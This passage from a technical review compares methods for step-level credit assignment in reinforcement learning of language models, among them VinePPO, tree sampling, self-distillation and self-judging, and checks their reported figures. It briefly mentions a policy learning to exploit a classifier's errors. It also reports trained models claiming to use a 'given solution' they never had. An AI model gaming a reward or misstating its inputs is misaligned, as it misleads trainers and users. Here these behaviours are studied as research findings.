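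To check the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the success rate at each step with 256 attempts. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the measured rate 70 to 90 percent of the time, while the critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 percent. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

VinePPO's accuracy seems too high for nine attempts per prefix. If the true success rate is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. Most prefixes must therefore have had success rates near 0 or 1, where the estimates have little noise. This fits another of the paper's findings, that most steps barely change the chance of success.

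Noise may still explain some individual rewards. In one example, the policy correctly rewrites (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as (4 + 3c)/7 + 14/7 and gets a reward of −0.3, then combines the fractions and gets +0.4. Neither step contains an error or an important insight. Both rewards depend on the success rate measured between the two steps, so a single measurement that was too low by chance would produce this pattern.

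The next table compares the two methods on MATH. The last two columns show how much sooner VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy.

| Model and hardware | PPO, seconds per training step | VinePPO, seconds per training step | Reduction in training steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, four A100s | 80 | 380 | 9× | 3.0× |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, eight H100s | 312 | 583 | 2.8× | 1.51× |

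The figures for the smaller model are slightly inconsistent. Taking one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, would reduce the time by a factor of 1.9. The discrepancy may arise because VinePPO ran faster early in training than it did on average. For the larger model, a full run of 1,000 steps would take about 1,300 GPU-hours with VinePPO and 690 with PPO, so VinePPO saves GPU time only if it stops early.

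VinePPO improved as the number of attempts rose from one to three to nine. It also learned faster than PPO in real time, even though each training step took longer. It reached higher final accuracy than GRPO too, but the timings compare it only with PPO. GRPO has no critic to train, so VinePPO's time advantage over GRPO could be smaller.

### Cutting where the policy is uncertain

VinePPO uses nine attempts to measure a step even when the policy was nearly certain of every token in it, and such a step can hardly change the success rate. Li proves that the variance in success rate across the possible next tokens is at most 1 minus the sum of their squared probabilities, a limit that a trainer can compute without any attempts. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, so the trainer can skip that position. Even when the limit is high, the choice may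 not matter, since the alternatives may be two ways of saying the same thing.

Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), by Guo and colleagues, uses a similar idea. Its version for short solutions, SPO-chain, marks every token the policy gave a probability below 0.9 and ends a segment after every five marks. In one solution, the policy mistakenly writes 600 × $300 instead of 24 × $300, and the "6" is marked. SPO-chain finishes the solution nine times from each segment boundary and applies the segment's advantage only to the marked tokens.

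With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, SPO-chain reached 56.7 percent, compared with 45.7 percent for GRPO, and took less time than VinePPO to generate its training data. But much of the gain over GRPO may not require extra attempts. When Guo and colleagues also restricted GRPO's updates to the marked tokens, GRPO reached 53.6 percent, which leaves 3.1 of the 11 points for the segment advantages. Without the restriction, SPO-chain scored 55.0 percent, so the gains from the two changes largely overlap.

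Segment length also mattered. Cutting after every two marks was slightly better than after every five, and cutting after every 100 was much worse. On MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, SPO-chain roughly matched VinePPO while making far fewer cuts.

### A stronger comparison policy from the same counts

Setlur and colleagues tried several provers, including the policy with N tries at each problem. If a single try succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Guo and colleagues point out that a trainer who has already measured p can use this formula instead of training a PRM. If a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, the success rate with four tries rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's reward is 0.25 instead of 0.10. If a step raises p from 0.8 to 0.9, its reward is less than 0.002 instead of 0.10. The formula shifts credit toward steps taken where the policy usually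 fails.

It also magnifies the noise there and introduces a bias. With a true p of 0.1 and eight attempts, putting the measured rate into the formula for four tries gives 0.29 on average instead of 0.34. A trainer can remove the bias by calculating the fraction of all possible groups of four among the eight attempts that contain a success. But if all eight fail, either calculation gives zero, so this prover can't help with a problem the policy never solves. Guo and colleagues propose adding the prover's progress to the policy's own success rate but don't report an experiment.

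### Sharing text in a tree

For long solutions, Guo and colleagues consider VinePPO impractical and use a tree instead. In SPO-tree, the policy writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete responses. The value of a segment is the success rate of the responses that pass through it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the segments that branch from the same point. Unlike VinePPO, SPO-tree also trains the policy on these responses.

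On MATH, the first two segments have 600 tokens each. If a full response has 2,000 tokens, the tree contains

6 × 600 + 36 × 600 + 216 × 800 = 198,000 tokens

compared with 432,000 for 216 separate responses. Most of the remaining cost is in the endings, which the responses don't share.

The responses in a branch are not independent, though, because the 36 responses from each opening share only six different second segments. At a success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the opening's estimate is 0.08 if the second segment has no effect on success and 0.20 if it fully determines success.

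SPO-tree also trains on some samples from earlier versions of the policy. To avoid training on 216 responses to one problem at once, it spreads them over eight iterations, and the policy changes during that time. This brings back a little of the mismatch that the method was supposed to avoid.

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a single A100, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems at three response limits.

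| Limit when tested | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | SPO-tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

In the 2,000-token stage, SPO-tree was also ahead of GRPO after the same amount of training time. Its lead nearly disappears when the policy has enough tokens to finish, so SPO-tree mostly taught the policy to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find. The listed settings also restrict SPO-tree's updates to low-probability tokens, but not GRPO's. That restriction alone raised GRPO's GSM8K score by 7.9 points, so the table probably overstates the tree's benefit.

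### Newer trees with fewer responses

*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses only 16 responses per problem, arranged in four trees that branch where the policy's next-token entropy is high. A shared segment receives the average GRPO advantage of the responses that contain it. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks and average response length.

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | TreeAdv (%) | GRPO tokens | TreeAdv tokens |
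|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | 29.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 13,373 | 9,962 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 59.6 | 60.6 | 62.0 | 15,693 | 12,073 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.6 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 7,025 | 6,171 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.9 | 23.3 | 26.4 | 2,794 | 5,894 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 57.5 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 15,000 | 13,439 |

TreeAdv beat GRPO each time, sometimes by less than a point, and in the last row both methods made the model worse. TreeAdv's credit rule also has the weakness that Setlur and colleagues found in raw values, because a pointless sentence in a strong branch still gets a positive advantage.

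A tree changes both which responses the policy trains on and how credit is assigned to them, so these results reflect both changes. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) separates them by applying ordinary GRPO advantages to the responses from its tree. That version produced fewer correct answers than the one with step-level advantages, which is better evidence that step-level credit itself helps.

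Some tasks have an obvious place to branch. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) has the policy propose an idea for an algorithm and write several programs based on it, then judges the idea by how well the programs perform. A tree may also provide little information wherever it branches, for instance because every response fails. *CATPO* (2026) tries to identify such trees and repair them before training.

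Sharing text doesn't automatically speed up the policy update, because training code usually processes each response separately and recomputes the shared beginning every time (*AREAL-DTA*, 2026). In the SPO-tree example above, code that processed each shared segment once would handle 2.2 times fewer tokens.

### Trees without extra sampling

The option that takes the least compute is to look for shared prefixes among the responses in an ordinary GRPO group. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025) introduce a method called TEMPO in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*. It uses the average outcome of all responses that share a prefix as that prefix's value. At each token where responses diverge, it adds the change in value to the usual advantage. On MATH, TEMPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 87.0 percent, compared with 82.4 for GRPO and 81.6 for PPO, in about the same training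 time as GRPO.

This is a large gain for so little computation, but the values come from very few responses. Once a response shares its prefix with no other, the value of that prefix is just the response's own outcome. The correction at the token where the response separates therefore counts the same outcome a second time, without testing whether that token was responsible for it.

In *LEAF*, Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in models that answer questions about speech or translate it. They group eight responses by shared prefixes at up to two positions and ignore any prefix that appears in only one response. A group of two still has a standard error of 0.35 at a success rate of 0.5. They also prove that shared prefixes cannot become more common further into a response, so choosing the positions with the most matches would favor the opening phrases.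 LEAF instead chooses positions where the policy generated an unlikely token. It did better than GRPO on both kinds of task, but shared prefixes may be scarce in long mathematical solutions.

### When the policy can't go back

Every method that makes extra attempts has to return to an earlier point. This is easy with text, because the trainer can feed the prefix back to the policy. A physical robot can't easily return to the exact moment before it dropped a cup.

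Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, therefore learn step rewards from complete past attempts. Their reward compares how often the policy took an action in a given situation during successes and during failures:

reward of a step = outcome reward + λ × log(frequency in successes ÷ frequency in failures)

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term, and the method caps the logarithm in both directions. If an action appears in 40 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, the logarithm is +1.39. The same situation rarely recurs exactly, so the method trains a classifier to distinguish steps in successes from steps in failures and estimates the ratio from its predictions. The classifier keeps learning from new attempts as the policy changes.

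Tsao and colleagues prove that, when actions have predictable results, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward. The proof uses exact counts, so it doesn't account for classifier errors.

The tests covered only robot control, in three simulated benchmarks and on a real robot arm. With π0, a pretrained robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters, the method took about half as many steps to reach 90 percent success. On the real arm, it exceeded 80 percent success on three tasks, while training on outcomes alone did not improve the policy on two of them. But when the robot learned from 200 successful demonstrations in simulation, the method did no better than an older imitation method that ignores outcomes.

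Tsao and colleagues suggest language models as future work, but the exact counts in their proof would help little there. Most long prefixes occur only once, so each step would receive the maximum or minimum reward depending on whether the final answer is correct, much as with an outcome reward. A classifier could generalise across similar prefixes, but it would be an external evaluator much like the prefix-trained one discussed earlier, and the policy could learn to exploit its errors.

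## Can the policy score itself once it has seen the answer or the feedback?

Finishing a solution many times from every step takes a lot of sampling. Self-distillation needs only one more reading of the response, by the self-teacher: the policy itself, with the correct answer or other feedback in its prompt. The reward is

reward of a token = log(probability with the extra information ÷ probability without it)

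SPRO's log-ratio compares two sets of weights. Here the weights can be the same, so the ratio reflects only the change of prompt.

Take the faulty pencil solution, and suppose the new prompt reveals that the answer is 7. With invented probabilities, three of its tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Without the answer | With the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" in line 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
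| "48" in line 2 | 0.88 | 0.22 | −1.39 |
| "8" in line 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 | −0.69 |

The mistake gets the largest penalty and the correct product almost none, whereas GRPO would penalise all three equally. The "8" also loses credit, although 48 ÷ 6 is 8, because it contradicts the answer in the prompt. The method can also reward tokens the policy didn't write. If the probability of "42" rises from 0.12 to 0.78, its reward is +1.87, so training can teach the correction directly.

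### SDPO

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues built a training method called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) on this reward in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. SDPO replaces GRPO's advantages with the log-ratios for the 100 most likely tokens at each position. If the only feedback is whether an answer is right, SDPO puts a correct response from the same group into the self-teacher's prompt.

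The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct on four sets of science questions and one tool-use task. The best scores within five hours of training average 70.0 percent for SDPO and 66.8 percent for GRPO. Most of that lead comes from chemistry with the Olmo model, where SDPO scored 80.0 and GRPO scored 56.7. GRPO scored higher on biology with both models.

In programming, the feedback also included runtime errors and failed tests. On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9 percent to 41.2 percent, and SDPO raised it to 48.8 percent. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. Training used feedback from half of the tests and scoring used all of them, apparently on the same 131 problems, so the results seem to measure progress on problems the policy had practised, though GRPO had the same advantage.

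Hübotter and colleagues tested how much token-level credit mattered by averaging SDPO's advantages over each response, so that every token in it received the same credit. This version still beat GRPO, so part of SDPO's gain comes from richer feedback rather than finer credit. Separate credit for each position did better, and using 100 candidate tokens per position did best.

SDPO's gain over GRPO grew with model size. It was slight for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, presumably because a weak model can't work out from the feedback what went wrong. The self-teacher also improved during training, and the final policy surpassed the initial self-teacher. The self-teacher worked best when it changed slowly. Two slowly changing versions reached 49.3 and 50.6 percent, and a frozen one reached 48.8 percent. When the self-teacher copied the policy at every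 update, the best score was 36.1 percent and training eventually diverged.

The extra computation is small because the self-teacher scores existing text without generating any. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, an SDPO training step took 467 seconds, and a second scoring pass of the same kind added 5 seconds.

### Learning from a worked solution

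In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the self-teacher a full worked solution instead. Their method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), trains the policy to match the self-teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO, best of 500 steps (%) | OPSD, step 100 (%) | OPSD, best of 100 steps (%) |
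|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Only the smallest model improved much more with OPSD than with GRPO. For the other two models, OPSD's lead depends on picking its best checkpoint for each benchmark. OPSD's saving in generated text is clearer, since it used one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

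Words such as reasoning connectives often differed more in probability than the mathematics did, so Zhao and colleagues capped each vocabulary entry's contribution. Without the cap, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's performance collapsed.

It is hard to tell how much the worked solution contributed. The policy wrote its responses with Qwen3's "thinking" mode off, while the self-teacher scored them with it on, so the two would have disagreed even without a solution in the prompt. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) includes a control for this, a self-teacher in thinking mode without the solution.

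### Scoring a step by what should come next

Probabilistic Process Supervision, the method in *P2S*, reverses the calculation by measuring how much a step raises the probability of a good solution.

The policy first writes several solutions with the correct answer in its prompt, and the trainer keeps the one that makes that answer most probable. This becomes the reference solution. The trainer then cuts each ordinary response into equal pieces and scores the prefix that ends with each piece:

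score = log(probability of the rest of the reference solution after this prefix) − log(the same probability with the prefix masked)

If the two logarithms are −30 and −40, the score is +10. Since the response and the reference may reach the same point at different times, the method tries several starting places in the reference and keeps the highest score. It scores the last piece by the probability of the correct answer.

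The method combines these step scores into one score per response, with more weight on later steps, and uses it only when every response in the group has failed. This helps the policy learn from those groups, but it doesn't identify which step to change, because the steps don't get separate advantages.

On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, three automatic judges rated 70.7 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct with this method, compared with 68.4 percent with supervised training followed by GRPO. On medical questions, the figures were 24.3 and 22.4 percent.

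### Likelier is not the same as useful

Bayes' rule connects the two calculations:

probability of the token given the feedback ÷ probability of the token = probability of the feedback given the token ÷ probability of the feedback

In the pencil example, the ratio for "48" is 0.22 ÷ 0.88, or one quarter, so writing "48" makes the feedback a quarter as probable. If the feedback were "this response succeeds", the reward would have the same form as the ideal implicit PRM's, so a token would earn credit exactly when it made success more likely. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) describes this reward as the ideal credit for a token.

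A real self-teacher differs from this ideal in two ways. First, a language model's probabilities under two prompts need not obey Bayes' rule. Second, "the answer is 7" is not the same information as "this response succeeds". If the policy guesses "7" without any working, the guess becomes much more likely once the answer is in the prompt, but the reasoning hasn't improved. "Wait, let me check" may become less likely, because a model that already has the answer has little need to check, even though checking would have let the policy catch its mistake.

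*PAST* (2026) gives a short proof that even a perfect self-teacher can be useless. Suppose a response is ten coin flips and counts as correct if they all match. The self-teacher is given the result of the policy's last flip and predicts that result at every position, so it would always succeed by itself. But the last flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, and nothing earlier in the response reveals which. Averaged over many responses, the self-teacher's predictions are therefore 50–50, the same as the policy's.

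### Three checks on the reward

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, propose asking three questions before using such a reward: whether it tracks success, whether it depends on feedback written about the same response it scores, and how the training loss uses it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on math problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME. For each response, an external judge wrote a helpful explanation and a misleading one. Each token's reward was the log-ratio between its probabilities with each explanation in the prompt.

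If the token credits are right, correct responses should earn more in total than incorrect ones, but the average reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one with an AUC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. The judge could pick the better solution about 94 percent of the time, so the information was available, but the policy's token probabilities didn't reflect it.

For the second question, Nguyen and colleagues compared feedback about the same response with feedback about a different response to the same problem. The AUC was 0.588 when the feedback was about the same response. When it was about a different one, the AUC was 0.512 or 0.416, depending on how they wrote the feedback. Part of the reward may therefore have measured whether a response matched the description in the feedback.

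Adding the token reward hurt training much more than its near-chance AUC might suggest. GRPO reached 64.2 percent with outcome rewards alone, but only 24.2 to 33.9 percent across five ways of adding the token reward. In a separate run, the 10 percent of tokens where the policy was least certain received 57 to 71 percent of the total token-level credit. A random reward can do a lot of damage when it is concentrated on such tokens.

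This is strong evidence against that reward, but the result may partly reflect how the explanations were written. The helpful ones hid some numbers and often included formatting advice, while the misleading ones gave explicit wrong values. The log-ratio could have reflected those differences instead of the mathematics.

The same team also found a case where self-distillation worked. They trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on biology questions, adding only the correct answer to the self-teacher's prompt. The AUC was 0.924 with thinking mode off and 0.813 with it on, and accuracy rose by 27 and 28 points respectively. They suggest using the AUC as a test before training. This takes little compute and is probably worth doing, but a high AUC doesn't prove that individual steps receive the right credit, because in a multiple-choice question the final answer alone could separate right responses from wrong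 ones.

### Does the penalty fall on the mistake?

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) collected wrong solutions to logic puzzles and math problems from three models. They had other language models mark the faulty sentences, then compared the self-teacher's reaction to those sentences with its reaction to sound sentences in the same solution.

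When the prompt included a reference solution, the self-teacher's probabilities changed only slightly more at the mistakes than elsewhere. On the hardest problems, Qwen3-1.7B slightly raised the probability of the wrong tokens. The one clear exception was Olmo-3-32B on the logic puzzles, where it lowered the probability of the wrong tokens.

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires searching for where the two solutions diverge. A model that only assigns probabilities never writes out that comparison. When the reference solution in the prompt was replaced with a GPT-5.2 critique that quoted the faulty sentences, the self-teacher did react at the mistakes. The effect was several times larger in most cases.

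GPT-5.2 had also helped confirm which sentences were faulty, so the critiques may match the labels too closely. The improvement came largely from a stronger model. Qwen3-1.7B's own critiques quoted a sentence near a marked mistake in only about a fifth of the solutions, and its reaction to them was much weaker.

### Credit for phrases that fit any problem

A self-teacher can also reward text that has nothing to do with the problem. In one programming example in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, "import" and "To solve this problem efficiently" earned about as much as the choice of algorithm. The paper's method, CREDIT, swaps in an unrelated problem, keeps the response and feedback the same, and recomputes the probabilities:

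new reward = old reward − 0.1 × log(probability with the unrelated problem)

A stock phrase with a probability of 0.9 under the unrelated problem gains only 0.01, while a problem-specific word with a probability of 0.01 gains 0.46. Training therefore shifts toward words that depend on the problem.

On science and tool-use tasks like those in the SDPO experiments, CREDIT raised the average from 66.0 to 67.0 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 63.8 to 68.2 percent for an OLMo model. Most of the OLMo gain came from biology and tool use, where plain SDPO had done badly. In programming, strengthening the correction beyond a factor of 0.1 steadily lowered accuracy.

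The comparison with GRPO is less reliable. GRPO averages 58.4 percent for Qwen3-8B in this paper, but 70.4 percent in the SDPO paper, where Hübotter and colleagues tuned it separately. That is higher than CREDIT's score. The training runs weren't identical, but a large lead over GRPO may be due as much to how the baseline was tuned as to self-distillation.

### Models that think at length

The problem with "Wait, let me check" becomes serious for models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with worked solutions in the self-teacher's prompt. All five models' average scores on three math competitions fell, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports losses of 8.3 to 10.8 points for Qwen3-4B in a similar experiment.

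Short training responses don't explain the drop in accuracy. When a larger model scored Qwen3-1.7B's responses without seeing a solution, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 37.2 to 39.2 percent. When the larger model's prompt included the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0 percent. Giving only the final answer did less harm than giving the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues traced the damage to points where several continuations are plausible. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, adding the solution cut the share of such positions from about 8 percent to 3.5 percent. Words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the larger model had rewarded when it had no solution, were penalized once the solution was added. The trained models wrote shorter responses with less checking and backtracking. They did as well as before or better at limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but worse at higher limits. A developer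 who wants short answers might accept that trade-off.

This fits the OPSD results better than it first seems to. Zhao and colleagues trained on responses written with thinking mode off. When Kaur and colleagues did the same, Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed at 59 percent. In the OPSD paper, the same model had gained only 0.2 points by step 100.

Some policies also learn to mention a solution they don't have. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), trained models wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when their prompt contained only the question. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce this by shifting the self-teacher's internal activations away from citing the solution and toward reconsidering. They report that both behaviours returned to their original rates and that accuracy was higher than with plain OPSD.

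### Letting the outcome decide the direction

A more cautious fix uses the outcome reward to determine whether a response's tokens become more or less likely, and the self-teacher only to determine by how much, so a wrong answer can no longer receive positive credit. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the weight for a token in a failed response is its old probability divided by its new one. In the pencil solution, the penalties for "60", "48" and "8" would be in the ratio 1 : 4 : 2.

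*GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) spreads these weights over longer passages. It starts a segment where the self-teacher strongly disagrees with a token and ends it when the policy's uncertainty rises to 1.5 times its starting level. All tokens in the segment share the first token's weight. Segments with more disagreement get larger penalties in a failed response and less credit in a successful one.

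| Qwen3-4B | GRPO (%) | OPSD (%) | GEAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 36.3 | 50.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.4 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| MATH | 83.6 | 86.1 | 87.9 |
| ToolSandbox (tool use) | 34.6 | 27.9 | 42.3 |

These gains are large given that GEAR, with the published settings, only multiplies each advantage by a number between 0.9 and 1.1. Weighting tokens one by one, without segments, raised accuracy on a held-out math test only from 67.6 to 68.3 percent, while the full method reached 73.9. The segments therefore seem to matter far more than the token scores. Running GEAR with randomly placed segments would show whether the self-teacher is selecting the right passages.

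### Trusting the self-teacher less when it disagrees

DemoPSD, by Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, keeps the self-teacher's direction but weakens it where its probabilities differ most from the policy's. The policy trains toward a blend:

target probability ∝ (self-teacher's probability)^(1 − α) × (policy's probability)^α

The weight α grows with the disagreement, up to 0.15. At that maximum, and ignoring other tokens, the target for "48" in the pencil solution would be 0.31 instead of the self-teacher's 0.22.

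Li, Shi and colleagues treat strong disagreement as a sign that the self-teacher is relying on the answer, so DemoPSD weakens the correction there. But as the example shows, strong disagreement can also mean that the policy has made a mistake, and DemoPSD weakens the correction in that case too.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DemoPSD averaged 65.1 percent on four sets of science questions, compared with 63.4 for SDPO and 60.5 for GRPO. However, one setting was tuned separately for each subject, and with less favourable values the lead over SDPO sometimes disappeared. The results on GPQA, a harder set of science questions that neither method trained on, are more convincing. DemoPSD finished at 54.4 percent and SDPO at 46.5, with SDPO's chemistry score falling from 40 to 29 percent during training.

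### What the method needs from outside

The methods differ in where the extra information comes from and in whether it helps when every response in a group fails.

| Method | What the self-teacher or trainer uses | Where it comes from | Any signal if the whole group fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO, science questions | a correct response from the group | the policy and an answer checker | no |
| SDPO, programming | errors and failed tests | the test programs | yes |
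| OPSD | a worked solution | a stronger model | yes |
| Probabilistic Process Supervision | the correct answer | the answer key | yes |
| GEAR | the correct answer | the answer key | no |
| DemoPSD | a correct response from the group | the policy and an answer checker | no |
| AIME runs by Nguyen and colleagues | written explanations | an external judge | no |

SDPO on science questions comes closest to a self-generated reward, since the policy also writes the example and the checker only has to verify it. OPSD needs no second model during training, but a stronger model wrote the solutions beforehand. In the AIME runs, the judge read every response, so training still needed an external evaluator, and the policy's probabilities were used to turn its feedback into rewards.

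Giving the self-teacher more information doesn't always help the policy learn more. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of extra information on three agent benchmarks. How much the information helped the self-teacher solve a task was a poor predictor of how much the policy would learn. A better predictor was whether the information changed the self-teacher's probabilities more at the policy's mistakes than elsewhere.

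Removing the outside information can be even worse. In one CREDIT experiment, the self-teacher's prompt included the thinking text from an earlier attempt but not the solution that followed it. Accuracy on the programming problems rose to 57.1 percent within 35 training steps, faster than with the solution included, but then fell to 26.7 percent.

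## Can the policy judge its own steps or trust its own confidence?

Self-distillation needs a correct answer or other feedback for each problem. A trainer who has neither can ask the policy to write a verdict on its own steps, or reward it for being confident. Both methods can work without a second model or an answer key, but then nothing outside the policy can reveal its confident mistakes.

### Finding errors in other models' solutions

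Reinforcement learning on final answers alone can make a model good at finding faulty steps. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted several models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 reached F1 scores of 83.7 and 83.5 without training on PRM labels. The best PRM in the comparison, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen team, scored 78.3. Part of this lead may come from extra computation, since the reasoning models write an analysis before their verdict, while the PRM scores the solution in one pass.

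To watch the skill develop, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems with rewards only for final answers. Its accuracy and ProcessBench scores rose together. On the GSM8K and MATH portions, F1 rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, faster than accuracy. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to find errors without step labels. But a base model has little practice at following instructions, so some of the early rise may come from learning to give a verdict in the requested format.

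The models judged solutions more accurately when they could solve the problem themselves. By the paper's counts, QwQ-32B's verdicts were right for 83 percent of the problems it solved and 72 percent of those it failed. For Qwen2.5-32B, which had no such reinforcement learning, the figures were 73 and 31 percent. Feng and colleagues conclude that solving and judging are linked skills, though hard problems could also make both more difficult. Either way, a policy's verdicts are least reliable on the problems it gets wrong, where a trainer most needs them.

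Showing Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own solution before it judged someone else's raised its F1 score from 45.1 to 58.8. (The paper prints 63.9, but the four scores average 58.8.) Doing the same with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 slightly lowered their scores, perhaps because they already work through the problem while judging.

### Choosing among its own solutions

Feng and colleagues then had QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 score their own solutions to competition problems and pick the best one, a method they call Self-PRM. The table gives accuracy with 64 solutions per problem. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

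| Method | QwQ-32B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | CNMO 2024 | DeepSeek-R1: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| 72B PRM | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Self-PRM | 90.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| At least one solution right | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 88.9 |

On these models, the existing PRM made little difference compared with a majority vote. Over all sample sizes from 8 to 64, it did worse in 5 of 24 comparisons, better in 2 and equally well in 17. Feng and colleagues say that existing PRMs often do worse, which seems too strong. Self-PRM's gains are also small. With 64 solutions, each model solved two more problems out of 78 than with a majority vote.

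Self-assessment can be weak on hard problems. On one olympiad problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, but only 2 of those 55 were right. Three of the 64 were right overall, so a solution picked at random from all 64 was slightly more likely to be right than one picked from those the model approved. The next table adds up the paper's counts for all the hard problems it lists.

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
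|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 12 | 14 |
| Right solutions approved | 6 of 18 (33%) | 37 of 107 (35%) |
| Wrong solutions approved | 168 of 750 (22%) | 165 of 789 (21%) |
| Approved solutions that were right | 3% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote more correct solutions, and the two models approved correct and incorrect solutions at almost the same rates. This weakens Feng and colleagues' interpretation of the last row as a sign that stronger models judge themselves more reliably. A reward based on these verdicts would favour correct solutions only slightly, and most of the responses it rewarded would be incorrect.

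### Training on the policy's own verdicts

Self-PRM chooses between finished solutions without changing the policy. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy on its own judgments of single steps. At each point in a solution, the policy writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The solution continues from the candidate with the most wins. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse texts, then makes that candidate more likely relative to the one with the fewest wins.

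They chose comparisons because scoring is harder. In one test, GPT-4o's comparisons of steps agreed with human judgments 88 percent of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32 percent of the time. Part of this gap arises because a random guess between two steps is right half the time.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues first trained a PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K, used it to find pairs of good and bad steps, and had OpenAI's o1 explain which was better. They then trained the policy on about 4,200 of these examples, so its judgments come indirectly from human annotators and a stronger model.

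After three rounds of training on its own preferences, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 55.7 percent on six math benchmarks, up from 51.3, and the 72-billion-parameter policy averaged 60.6, up from 55.9. An older version of the method, which judges whole responses, raised the smaller model's average by 1.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.3. But about four-fifths of the larger model's gain comes from two small benchmarks, where it solved eight more problems, and it gained one point on MATH.

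The policies didn't become better judges over the three rounds. On 500 held-out pairs, the smaller model's accuracy went from 92.8 percent to 92.2 percent, and the larger model's was 95.6 percent before and after. The policies' writing did change. On MATH, the larger model's solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became 58 percent longer. This change may come from better reasoning, or only from a judge that favors longer steps.

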